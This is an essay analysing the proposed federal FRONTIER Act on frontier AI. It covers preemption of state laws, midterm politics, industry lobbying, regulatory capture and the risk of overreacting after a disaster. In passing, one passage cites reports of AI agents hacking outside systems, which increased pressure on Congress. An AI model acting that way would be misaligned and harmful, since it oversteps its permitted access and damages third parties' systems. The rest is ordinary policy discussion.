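Companies want preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, more than any other part of these bills. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas it covers: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the main laws the sponsors have in mind: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court would have to decide whether "new" duties include ones that states adopted before the federal law.

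States could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI and enforce laws that apply to everybody. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it would probably survive. SB 53's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers might also survive, since it falls outside the three areas. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, which is more than many preemption laws allow.

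The bill overrides state law on a narrower range of subjects than the June draft did, but it drops the draft's three-year limit. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the draft and then endorsed the revised bill, according to Capitol Releases. The missing end date deserves more attention because, if the federal rules went out of date, states couldn't fill the gap until Congress acted again.

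### After the midterm elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed dies when its term ends on January 3, and supporters have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's last action as its referral to committees on July 23.

The election nevertheless changed who will write the next version. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she published her own framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers. Federal testing and liability are therefore more likely than they were in the summer.

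President Trump can veto any federal AI bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so a new federal law before 2029 will probably need substantial Republican support, most likely in exchange for preempting state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to outlast the election, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, which suggests that investors also expected stricter rules, though share prices fall for many reasons.

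### What pushes each way

Most campaign money supports a light touch, but the industry is divided. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Legislators on either side can now find industry money, so company spending alone is a less convincing explanation for government inaction than it was.

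Fear of losing to China can justify either more government control or less. In September Trump said the race had no "second place" and promised never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also played down cooperation with China, a week after the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But a president who believes that the winner takes everything has a strong motive to guard the laboratories, direct their research and control who gets their models. The same belief could support a light touch while the United States leads comfortably and a national project if the lead shrinks.

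State AI laws create pressure for a federal law, even among people who dislike regulation, because companies would rather meet one set of rules than several. That pressure alone hasn't persuaded Congress to preempt state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Companies that want preemption will probably have to accept real federal duties in return, and each new state law makes that deal more attractive to them.

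Public opinion favors more rules. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and few people choose a senator based on frontier AI policy. Nearby data centers and higher electricity bills affect them more directly, and opposition to those is strong in both parties. Politicians could address much of this opposition with cheaper power and money for local schools, which the executives offered Trump in September, without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

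Accidents make the danger easier for politicians to see. According to Rozen, reports of AI agents hacking outside systems and warnings from researchers who had left the companies increased the pressure on Congress. That pressure led to negotiations and a voluntary accord within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, but it has not yet led to a law.

### Capture by industry

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees at the public's expense. This usually happens because the companies know the subject best, employ most of the experts and have time to comment on every draft, and only rarely through bribery. An official who needs their models and engineers, and may want a job with them later, can come to share much of their outlook.

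Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other" under the September accord. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor the effort, and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. An overseer chosen with the companies' help would have little reason to ask them to do more.

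Capture can also enter a statute through details few voters will read. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but can't lower them. The sponsors may have wanted to spare small companies as costs fall. But better algorithms could let a developer train a dangerous model with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the agency couldn't act until Congress changed the law. Verifiers would also be immune from suits over a catastrophe at a company they assessed, unless a victim proved willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Verifiers might be reluctant to accept the work without some immunity, but this much leaves careless ones with little to fear except losing their licenses.

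None of this proves that the industry wrote the bill. The change that won over Public Knowledge went against what companies wanted, and a captured drafting process would be unlikely to produce penalties of $1 million a day for hiding an audit. Critics with no money also got changes, which is a fair test of whether the process was captured. The greatest danger is a bargain in which Congress overrides state laws at once but the federal agency never gets the staff, money or political support to replace them. Companies would then face fewer rules while the public believed a regulator was overseeing them.

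### Overreaction after a disaster

The opposite failure is to restrict too much after a catastrophe, when any restriction can look justified. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people then used less heating, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. A government that switched off every frontier model after an attack could similarly disable systems that hospitals or network defenders relied on.

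An emergency order is worth its cost only if it removes enough danger. A 45-day suspension that cost $5 billion would be worthwhile against a possible $1 trillion catastrophe if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. It would not be worthwhile against a $1 billion accident, even one that was otherwise certain to happen. The FRONTIER Act treats both as catastrophic, because its definition starts at $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A secretary could suspend models out of fear of the smaller danger, or be reluctant to act on the larger one until it was certain.

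A president could also use a real disaster as a pretext to act against a company he disliked. Expiry dates, written findings and court review make this harder, and the FRONTIER Act has all three, though its court review comes late. Legislators drafting a law in the week after a mass-casualty attack might leave these safeguards out.

One failure can also lead to the other. If an industry-friendly law lets the danger grow unnoticed, the eventual accident will probably be worse, and voters will trust neither the companies nor the agency that vouched for them. The officials who then take control would have little experience running or inspecting a frontier laboratory. Developers who want to keep making their own decisions therefore have a selfish reason to accept a competent regulator early, although the benefit comes later and goes partly to their rivals.
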